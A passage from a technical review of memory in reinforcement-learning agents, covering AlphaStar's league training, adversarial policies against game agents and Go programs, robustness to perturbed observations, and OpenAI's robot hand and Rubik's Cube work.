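It is less clear whether the probes reveal plans. Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent intends to attack a tower or simply does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. A probe could predict the attack in either case. Five heroes walking towards a tower are likely to attack it whatever is in their memory, and neither paper compares the probes with a predictor that sees only the current observation. The researchers also did not alter the hidden state to see whether the attack would change.

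The probes were also trained on self-play, so they are most reliable in matches that resemble it. Neither paper reports what the probes indicated during OpenAI Five's 42 defeats in the Arena, when a warning would have been most useful.

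## AlphaStar and how strong game-playing agents are beaten

OpenAI Five trained against copies of itself and lost ten matches in a row to a team that played nothing like it. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, ran into the same problem with self-play in StarCraft II, a strategy game with no single best strategy. Like OpenAI Five, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar had an LSTM at its core, but it trained in a league of agents, some of which learned only to exploit the others. AlphaStar reached the game's highest rank in 2019. That year, researchers at Berkeley showed that opponents with almost no skill at a game could reliably beat strong self-play agents, including some with memory.

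### Imitation first

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see enemy units only near their own, so they have to scout and remember what they find. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

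AlphaStar's network receives a list of visible units, uses attention to relate them to one another, and feeds the result to a deep LSTM. Later layers choose the parts of an action one at a time: what to do, with which units, where, and when to look at the game again. The published comparisons of network designs do not isolate the LSTM, so its contribution is as uncertain as it is in OpenAI Five.

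DeepMind first trained the network to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and no discounting. To keep the agent exploring sensible strategies, DeepMind penalised it when its action probabilities moved away from the imitation network's, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game.

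OpenAI Five had needed a shaped reward to learn at a practical speed, and AlphaStar used human data for a similar purpose. In a simplified test with one map and one race, the agent trained with human data had an Elo rating of 1,540 (Elo measures skill from wins and losses). Without any human data it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot.

### What self-play misses

DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (2019), published alongside the paper, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the problem with plain self-play. The table shows the row player's payoff.

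| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent mostly plays rock. Training against itself teaches it to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent seems to improve steadily, but the third version loses to the first.

The agent's results against itself also don't show how weak it is. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each will average 0 against its own copy, as any policy would. An opponent that always plays paper wins an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$ per game against it. A policy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against it per game, on average. Only an equal mix of all three moves has an exploitability of zero. When both players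 use that mix, the game is at its Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, trains the agent against a mixture of all its past versions. This stops the cycling, but it only prepares the agent for strategies that those versions have played. If none of them has ever played scissors, an agent that always plays paper never loses. In StarCraft, the equivalent of scissors might be an air force, which takes thousands of steps to build and use well. An agent that has only learned to fight on the ground will do worse when it first tries this, so with ordinary exploration it tends to abandon the attempt.

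### The league

AlphaStar's league contained three types of agent, all starting from the imitation network. DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as additional opponents, creating almost 900 in 44 days.

- **Main agents**, one per race, had to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
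- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained only against the main agents. When one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. It then had to find a weakness afresh.
- **League exploiters**, two per race, trained against all past players and looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. After saving a copy, DeepMind reset them with a probability of 25%.

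Main agents played difficult past opponents more often than easy ones. If $x$ is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the system chose that opponent with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. The agent therefore keeps facing a rare but effective counter-strategy until it can handle it, whereas if every opponent were equally likely, the agent could keep losing to that strategy and still win most of its games.

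Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in the simplified setting, using main agents only:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

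Self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but that agent forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. Adding main exploiters to the last arrangement raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's resistance to exploitation, measured separately, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

These gains are large, but the test may favor the full league. The opponents used to compute the Elo ratings included twenty league exploiters from an earlier stage of full league training, and only the full league had trained against opponents of that type. The main training run provides better evidence. During that run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against separately trained opponents that followed particular human strategies.

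### Grandmaster rank and the argument about speed

In its first matches against professionals, in December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. But it could observe all visible units on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera, and it gave commands directly, without a mouse. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the wins to better decisions and noted that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either player. Five days later DeepMind added that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than the players'.

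AlphaStar's bursts of speed matter more than its average speed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings and found that professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat. Their higher peaks tended to include redundant clicks and rapid repeated commands, such as those for producing new units, which matter to the game but need less precision. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second peak of nearly 500 actions a minute or more, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concludes that speed substantially influenced the result, which seems right.

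MaNa then beat a prototype that had to use a camera, by repeatedly exploiting its poor handling of its units. The camera also makes memory more important, since the agent has to remember what is happening elsewhere on the map. Korzekwa noticed that this version coped worse with events on opposite sides of the map. But it had trained for only seven days, and one game isn't enough to tell whether the cause was poor memory, poor camera control, or a weakness that the earlier agents shared.

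DeepMind set tighter limits for the final version of AlphaStar, which had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Wünsch, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, considered this fair. In the simplified setting, agents trained without a limit on their actions were weaker than those trained with one (1,392 against 1,540), possibly because they perfected combat control and learned fewer strategies. These agents were tested against other agents, so the result doesn't show how much speed helps against people.

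The final AlphaStar agents played 90 games on the public European server, 30 with each race. They won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. This placed them above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players and in the Grandmaster league, which is limited to the top 200 players in each region. Opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know when they were facing AlphaStar, because it used anonymous accounts.

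Anonymity made AlphaStar's ranking fairer, but it also protected the agent from opponents who, knowing they were playing an AI, could try one plan after another, as people did in OpenAI Five's Arena. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Korzekwa describes recordings of suspected AlphaStar games from that summer in which the agent trapped itself in its base with its own buildings or kept using a failing tactic. After seeing the final version, MaNa could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

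### Winning by lying down

A main exploiter faces a moving target, because the main agents learn from their defeats. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, made the task easier by freezing the victim, as a company would freeze a system that it had tested and released. The victim then becomes part of the adversary's environment:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

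Here $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, $a_v$ is the victim's action and $\pi_v$ is the victim's fixed policy. The adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and needs no access to the victim's weights. If the victim is recurrent, its hidden state is also part of the environment, so the adversary can learn to influence it.

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it for winning.

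| Game | Victims | Adversary's behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass (a runner must get past a blocker) | 1, without memory | Lies on the ground in a contorted position | Wins 86%; a normal blocker wins 47% |
| Kick and Defend (a penalty shoot-out) | 3, LSTM | Never stands up | Beats the median victim more often than normal opponents do |
| Sumo Humans | 3, LSTM | Kneels in the centre of the ring | One victim falls over in 88% of games; wins 62% and 45% against the others, less than normal opponents |
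| Sumo Ants (four-legged robots) | 4, LSTM | No reliable method | Does poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner often fell over without the adversary ever touching it. To find out why, the researchers masked the runner by replacing its observation of the opponent's body with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of games against the same adversary, but against a normal blocker, masking raised its losses from 47% to 78% of games. The runner was therefore using information about its opponent that normally helped, and the adversary had learned body positions that made this information harmful. The researchers report a similar trend in the other games.

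Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have done the same, using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and both Sumo games, so the adversary needed particular positions it had found through training there. In Kick and Defend they won up to 30% to 50%, so some of the adversary's success against that game's recurrent victims may have come simply from being strange.

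Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against the normal blocker. Training against a mix of both opponents largely avoided this. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, which won at least as often as the original adversary had. These new adversaries won through physical contact, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

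The clearest results (the 86% win rate, the masking figures and the retraining) all come from the one victim without memory. A victim can therefore fail this way without recurrence, and the LSTM victims in two other games show that recurrence doesn't reliably prevent the failure. Gleave and colleagues didn't train recurrent and memoryless victims for the same game, so their results can't show which type is easier to attack. Both Sumo games used LSTMs, so something else must explain the difference between them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's body gives an adversary more joint positions to manipulate (24 against 15), although four legs probably also make a robot harder to topple.

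### Memory as a filter and as a carrier of errors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, made the missing comparison, but for a different attack. Their adversary alters the agent's observations within a fixed limit, much as a faulty sensor might, without changing the environment. They prove that an agent facing a fixed adversary of this kind is in a POMDP, because the true state is hidden from it. The best policy may therefore need information from the past even if the original task did not.

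A small example is a grid with a goal and several traps, in which the adversary can make the agent's position appear one cell off. An agent following the best memoryless policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with just eight memory states almost completely cancels the adversary's effect.

For larger tasks, they trained simulated walking robots with memoryless and LSTM policies. Some agents trained normally, while others trained in alternation with an adversary that was learning to lower their reward. The researchers then attacked every agent in six ways and recorded its lowest average reward. They trained 21 agents of each type, and the table gives the one with median robustness.

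| Robot | Memoryless | LSTM | Memoryless, trained with adversary | LSTM, trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

An LSTM alone offered little protection and did worse than the memoryless policy on HalfCheetah. After training with an adversary, the LSTM did better than the memoryless policy on all four robots, although the gap on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes. The Ant agent's reward still fell from 5,612 without an attack to 716 with one. Adding a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the observation raised the reward under attack to 3,765. The researchers did not test a memoryless agent with both the adversary and the penalty, so it is unknown how much the LSTM contributed to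 that improvement.

A simple memory shows how the past can help. Suppose the hidden state is a running average, $h_t = k\,h_{t-1} + (1-k)\,o_t$, with $k = 0.9$. If every observation contains an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, the typical error in $h_t$ settles at

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{1+k}} \approx 0.23\,\sigma,$$

less than a quarter of the original. But if an attacker shifts every observation by the same amount $\delta$, the average moves by $0.9\,\delta$ within 22 steps and eventually by all of $\delta$. Averaging protects against random errors and hardly at all against consistent ones, and an attacker can choose to be consistent. This fits Hausknecht and Stone's finding that a recurrent agent kept more of its Atari score when frames went blank at random.

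An LSTM can also store a single observation at nearly full strength, which the T-maze requires. If someone swaps the road sign for the opposite one at the first step, a well-trained agent turns the wrong way 70 steps later, even though every later observation was correct. Hidden triggers rely on the same ability. Making the agent forget faster would limit the damage but also stop it from solving the maze.

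Recent tests on larger agents are consistent with this. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of four agents that act using a recurrent world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of their actions. Across 20 tasks, early or frequent disturbances did the most harm. Attacks aimed at the agents' internal state or value estimates could do as much damage as attacks aimed at their actions. An early error can persist in the hidden state, but also in the world, since a robot that has fallen is still down even if it has no memory of the error. The benchmark didn't include memoryless agents for comparison, so it can't separate these two effects.

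The robustness that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found probably wouldn't have helped the runner in You Shall Not Pass. The runner correctly observed the adversary lying on the ground, so a memory would have had no error to average out. The runner lacked experience with such opponents. Training with a learned adversary also helped Zhang, Chen and colleagues' agents against other types of attack within the same limit, whereas the retrained runners still lost to new adversaries.

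### Defences and their limits

The most thorough test of repeated retraining comes from the board game Go, where both players see the whole board. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, combines self-play training with a search through possible moves. An adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo won 97% of games by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateurs easily beat this adversary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

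*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added ring positions to the program's training games. New adversaries still beat the improved program, and one won 91% of games with an entirely different trick. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and retraining the program, for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, then won 81% of games, though it did worse when the program searched more moves. Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's image-processing network with a transformer, which also lost to ring attacks. They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. Neither program relied on a recurrent memory, so the weakness comes more from this way of training than from recurrence.

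League training seems to reduce exploitability but not eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in the fighting game Street Fighter, agents were harder to exploit when trained with a league, or with a related method that also builds up a population of opponents, than when trained against a fixed opponent. But an exploiter trained with PPO still learned to beat every agent in more than half of its games.

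Cooperative games need a different kind of adversary, because a partner trained to make the team fail can refuse to do its part, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that rules out such sabotage. One of its adversaries revealed that the victim always expected the two agents to pass each other clockwise. Agents trained with the method were more robust. In games with more than two parties, the attacker need not be an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks by agents that belong to neither side, and notes that PATROL, an existing defence, assumes exactly two agents with opposed interests.

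When an agent is trained against an adversary that disturbs its observations, the adversary's strength has to be chosen carefully. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an attack that is too strong makes the task impossible, so the agent has nothing to learn from, while a weak one teaches it little. Work on certification, which includes *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), avoids relying on whichever attacks the developers thought to try. It proves that an agent's performance cannot fall below some level as long as the disturbance stays within a stated limit. Gleave's adversaries had no such limit, since they could take up any position the game allowed.

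## OpenAI's robot hand: memory that adjusts to the physical world

The hidden facts in StarCraft are mostly enemy units out of sight, whereas a robot has to cope with hidden physical properties. It can't tell from a single camera image how heavy an object is, how slippery its own fingers are or how strongly a worn motor pulls. These properties change slowly, and the robot can learn about them by acting and observing what happens.

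Heess, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) that a recurrent policy can do this in simulation. Their agent had to swing a pole upright by moving the cart that carried it. The pole's length varied between episodes, and the agent observed the pole's angle and the cart's position but not the length or any velocity. An agent with an LSTM solved the task every time, while a memoryless agent failed entirely. The missing velocities alone could have caused that failure, so the researchers also gave a memoryless agent the velocities. It solved the task only partly and less reliably than the LSTM agent, and the researchers attribute this to its inability to work out the pole's length.

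Two years later, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) applied the idea to a physical robot that pushed objects. Its recurrent policies, trained only in simulation, performed about as well on the real robot as in the simulator. OpenAI then tried the same approach on a five-fingered robot hand, which is much harder to control.

### Turning a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM policy to control the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints moved by tendons. The hand had to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 targets, dropped the block, or gone 80 seconds without reaching the current target. About twelve times a second, the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the block and chose how far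 to move each joint. OpenAI trained the policy by PPO, with the same software it used for OpenAI Five. The policy earned reward for bringing the block closer to the target orientation, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block.

The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. For example, it applied forces directly to the joints, whereas the real hand moves them with tendons. OpenAI therefore used domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied the masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by one between 0.7 and 1.3, and joint damping by one between 0.3 and 3, and kept these values throughout the episode. It also added delays, sensor noise and small random forces.

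Randomisation increased the simulated experience the policy needed to reach the same level from about 3 years to about 100. But on the real hand, the policy trained with every randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained with none. Leaving out only the variation in physical properties cut the median to 2.

### Why varied physics calls for memory

A small example shows why this kind of training favours a policy with memory. Suppose a joint is at distance $x_t$ from its target, and a command $u_t$ moves it by $b\,u_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor:

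$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$$

A simple memoryless policy makes each command proportional to the distance, $u_t = -k\,x_t$, so the distance is multiplied by $1 - kb$ at each step. The best compromise is $k = 1$ whether $b$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 or anything from 0.1 to 1.9. The distance at least halves at each step with the narrower range, but may shrink by only 10% with the wider one. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value therefore takes up to 7 steps with the narrower range and up to 44 with the wider one.

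A policy with memory can compare its first command with the movement that followed, calculate $b = (x_1 - x_0)/u_0$, and reach the target on its second move. This works however wide the range is, so wider randomisation makes memory more valuable. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) describes sets of systems that a controller using recent history can keep stable but no single memoryless linear controller can.

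Training rewarded any use of the hidden state that led to more successes, without instructing OpenAI's policy to estimate anything. To test whether memory helped, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies without memory in the same randomised simulations, and these learned less well than the LSTM policy. Without randomisation, both types reached the same level in the same time, which suggests that the LSTM's advantage came from adapting to unknown physics.

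The LSTM policy also did better on the real hand, reaching an average of 18.8 targets in a row, compared with 4.7 and 4.6 for the two memoryless versions, which often got stuck and ran out of time. But the researchers ran these trials at different times, and repairs often changed the hand between them. When OpenAI tested the same LSTM policy again in 2019, on a modified hand, its average was only 4.0. Hardware changes can therefore affect the results as much as memory appeared to, so the simulated comparison is better evidence.

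### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

That drop to 4.0 also exposed a weakness of domain randomisation. Engineers had chosen the ranges by hand to suit one version of the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this with automatic domain randomisation. Each property has a lower and an upper limit, and both start at the value measured on the real hand, so training begins with almost no variation. The system then repeats these steps:

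1. It sets one property to one of its limits and draws the others at random from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy and records how many targets it reaches.
3. After 240 results for that limit, it takes the average. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outwards. If it is 10 or less, it moves the limit inwards.

The ranges thus grow only as fast as the policy learns to cope with them. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's Cube between 49 and 66 millimetres. Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall amount of variation by the average logarithm of the widths of the ranges:

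$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomised properties, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper limits for property $i$. The best cube policy reached 0.479, while a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges reached at most −0.569. The difference of 1.05 means the best policy's ranges were typically about $e^{1.05} \approx 2.9$ times as wide.

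On the block task, a policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 targets in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time with manually chosen ranges. A policy trained longer and with more computation averaged 32.0.

Randomisation can't vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. To cover such effects, Akkaya and colleagues let a second network disturb the robot's actions and push the cube. A network with random weights worked better than a trained adversary, probably because it produced more varied disturbances. An accurate simulator still mattered a great deal. On a simplified cube, modelling the tendons and calibrating the joints raised the real hand's average from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3.

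### The Rubik's Cube

A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. The policy had to carry out the moves by either flipping the whole cube to bring a new face to the top or rotating the top face by 90 degrees. OpenAI trained the policy for several months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

In each of ten trials per policy, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble of 26 rotations and 17 flips. This is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way, and no cube position requires more than 26 quarter turns to solve. The researchers also counted how often the hand completed at least half of the sequence (22 moves), which corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 rotations. Cameras tracked the cube's position in every trial, but in most trials sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces.

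| Training | Face angles measured by | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
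| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are imprecise because each comes from ten trials. Two of the six half-scramble successes completed exactly the 22 moves required, and one trial ended at move 42, one move short of the full scramble. The success rate for individual moves is a steadier measure. With the sensor cube, the best policy completed 268 moves and failed 8 times, a success rate of about 97%. At that rate, the chance of completing 43 moves in a row is about 28%.

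The researchers also disturbed the hand while it worked, in ways the policy had not been trained on. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. OpenAI reports that the policy still completed several flips and rotations under every disturbance, "though not at peak performance". Nobody measured success rates for these tests, so they show that the policy could keep working but not how reliably.

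### Wiping the memory in mid-task

Akkaya and colleagues didn't train a memoryless policy on the Rubik's Cube, so the results above don't show how much the LSTM contributed. They did run 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. In the trials that reached 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. Using only these trials kept the average from falling just because harder simulations dropped out. The policy was also much more likely to fail during the first few flips than during later ones.

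They then reset the policy's hidden state after the tenth and thirtieth flips. The next flip was clearly slower, after which the policy sped up again. The physics hadn't changed, so the erased memory must have contained useful information. Some of that information was probably short-term, because the policy doesn't observe velocities and has to infer them from recent positions. Failures stayed close to zero after a reset, perhaps because the cube was already well positioned in the hand.

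In another test, the researchers kept the hidden state but drew new physical properties. Flips again slowed for a while, and failures rose more than after a memory reset. The researchers suggest that the policy was still acting as if the old properties applied. This is plausible, but the new physics may well also have been harder, since a trial that has survived ten flips is likely to have fairly easy physics. A run that changed the physics and wiped the memory at the same time would have separated the two explanations.

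The clearest sign of slow adaptation comes from tests that disabled a random joint. When the joint was broken from the start, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips, too long for the cube's starting position to explain the improvement. When the joint broke after the tenth flip, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never quite matched its performance with a joint broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest the policy had "locked-in" earlier information, or had less time to learn about the fault.

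Probes of the hidden state gave further evidence. In the 2018 block policy, a probe applied after five seconds of handling predicted correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In the 2019 policies, accuracy for the cube's size rose from near chance to above 80%, but accuracy for its mass stayed at 50–60% in the Rubik's Cube policy. The plain-block policy retained more information about mass, possibly because it tossed the block while the Rubik's Cube policy turned the cube more carefully. Much as in the mazes of Lambrechts and colleagues, the memory seems to hold mainly what affects reward.

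The probe's accuracy for size also rose, from 68% to 83%, as training on the block widened the randomisation ranges. But the size estimate remained coarse. When a probe had to place the cube's size in one of eight bins, each about 2 millimetres wide, its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely bins to four.

This adaptation continued for much longer than the time covered by each piece of training data. Each piece was ten steps, or 0.8 seconds, so training probably carried errors back no further than that. Yet the estimate of size improved over several seconds, and the adjustment to a broken joint continued over dozens of flips. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, since the policy learns about its surroundings while its weights stay fixed. OpenAI Five was trained with a similarly short window, but its experiments couldn't show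 whether its memory reached further back.

### The dispute over "solving"

OpenAI announced the result under the title "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this misleading. According to Design News, his chief objection was that the hand relied on an existing algorithm to solve the puzzle. The Next Web reported that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism".

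OpenAI had a good answer on the algorithm. Its announcement named Kociemba's algorithm, and the paper states that the difficulty lay in sensing and control, which choosing the moves by computer doesn't make any easier. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, likewise say the project was about carrying out the rotations, and that the approach was largely the same as for the block apart from automatic randomisation.

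The hand's dependence on special sensors is a more serious limitation. OpenAI's announcement gave success rates of 60% and 20% without mentioning that they depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles, which it listed only among the prototypes. When only cameras tracked the cube, the rates were 20% and 0%, and the researchers had still cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the cameras could tell how far a face had turned. The hand also needed a motion-capture system to locate its fingertips. Its skill was real but tied to a well-equipped laboratory. *Bye Bye Bots* reports that OpenAI later disbanded the robotics team.

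### Recurrent policies in robots since 2025

Walking robots are now usually trained in randomised simulations. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes their policies as small networks with fewer than 10 million weights, trained mostly by PPO. Some are recurrent, and some keep estimating the robot's physical properties as it moves.

Many designs use memory more narrowly than OpenAI did. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trains a humanoid called TOCABI with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU compresses past observations into 24 numbers, which a memoryless network uses along with the current observation to choose actions. The GRU is also trained to encode in those numbers facts about the robot's state that are available only in simulation. In *AdaptManip* (2026),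 a Unitree G1 humanoid lifts and carries boxes. An LSTM estimates the state of the box, and a memoryless network controls the body. The researchers moved this system from simulation to the real robot without further tuning.

Domain randomisation doesn't always require a recurrent policy. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a memoryless network for several styles of movement, including walking, running and jumping, and runs it on a real humanoid 50 times a second. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) uses a memoryless policy for handling objects within the hand, again with domain randomisation. A cautious way of moving may work well enough across the whole range of conditions, as the fixed rule did for the joint with a narrow range of motor strengths.

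Performance also depends on the type of recurrent network. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) compares a GRU, an LSTM and a newer design called S6 on two simulated humanoids. Under ordinary training, S6 earned the most reward on both. The GRU earned the least, and its training became unstable on one of the humanoids. An extra training objective for the hidden state removed the instability and improved all three networks, though S6 only slightly.

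Some failures appear only on the physical machine. The block-turning hand got stuck when the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include, and it never rotated a ball more than a few times. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that the humanoid Digit failed completely at walking backwards. The paper's method corrects the simulator with recordings from the real robot and then retrains the policy, but the retrained policies failed in the same way. The method needs a first policy that works well enough to produce useful recordings, and falls are too chaotic for the simulator to match reliably.

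### When the estimate is wrong

Adaptation lets a robot work under conditions that nobody measured in advance, as it will often have to outside a laboratory. But its behaviour then depends on what it has stored about those conditions. In the joint example, suppose the policy has correctly estimated that the motor is very weak, with $b = 0.1$, and therefore commands $-10x$. If the motor's strength suddenly becomes 1.9, the next command moves the joint to 18 times the original distance on the other side of the target. The slow memoryless rule doesn't increase the distance at any strength in the range. The adaptive policy could correct its estimate one step later, but by then a robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

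OpenAI's hand seems to have had milder forms of this problem. It was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before it had much information. Akkaya and colleagues also had the impression that drops became more common after the hand had struggled with one rotation for a while. They suspect the policy had "forgotten" how the cube behaves during flips, though they didn't measure this.

A robot in regular use will also meet changes that were rare in its training. In the block simulations, friction and mass stayed the same for a whole episode, so training did little to teach the policy to detect sudden changes in them. A working robot may put down a light box and pick up a heavy one, or step from carpet onto a wet floor, without anyone resetting its memory. OpenAI's cube policy did adjust when the researchers changed the physics mid-trial, but it failed more often while adjusting.

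A separate estimator makes such errors easier to catch. If an LSTM outputs the position of a box, as in *AdaptManip*, engineers can compare that output with a measurement. OpenAI's policy has no such output, so when a probe reads the wrong size from its hidden state, the error could be in the policy's estimate or in the probe. An operator who knows that conditions have changed, for example after a repair, can also clear the memory. In the simulated trials, a reset caused some delay and almost no failures, but the cube was already resting safely in the hand. A walking robot whose memory was cleared in mid-stride would lose any estimate of its own speed stored there.

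## Agents that learn new tasks in memory, with fixed weights

OpenAI's robot hand adjusted to a broken joint while its weights stayed fixed. That ability was a by-product of training in varied simulations, whereas meta-reinforcement learning trains for it directly. The agent practises on many related tasks until it can learn a new one by updating only its hidden state. Two groups published this method for deep recurrent networks in November 2016. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a GRU, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind, 2016) used an LSTM.

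### Training across many tasks

In RL², each round of training starts with a randomly chosen task, such as a maze with a new layout. The agent gets several attempts at it, and its hidden state carries over from one attempt to the next. After the last attempt, the system clears the hidden state and picks another task. At every step the network receives the current observation, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag $d$ that shows whether an attempt has just ended:

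$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1},\, d_{t-1})$$

Training maximises the total reward from all attempts at a task, averaged over tasks $M$ from the training distribution $p$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Because rewards are summed across attempts, exploring can increase the total. An agent that spends its first attempt searching a maze gets less reward on that attempt but can go straight to the target on later ones.

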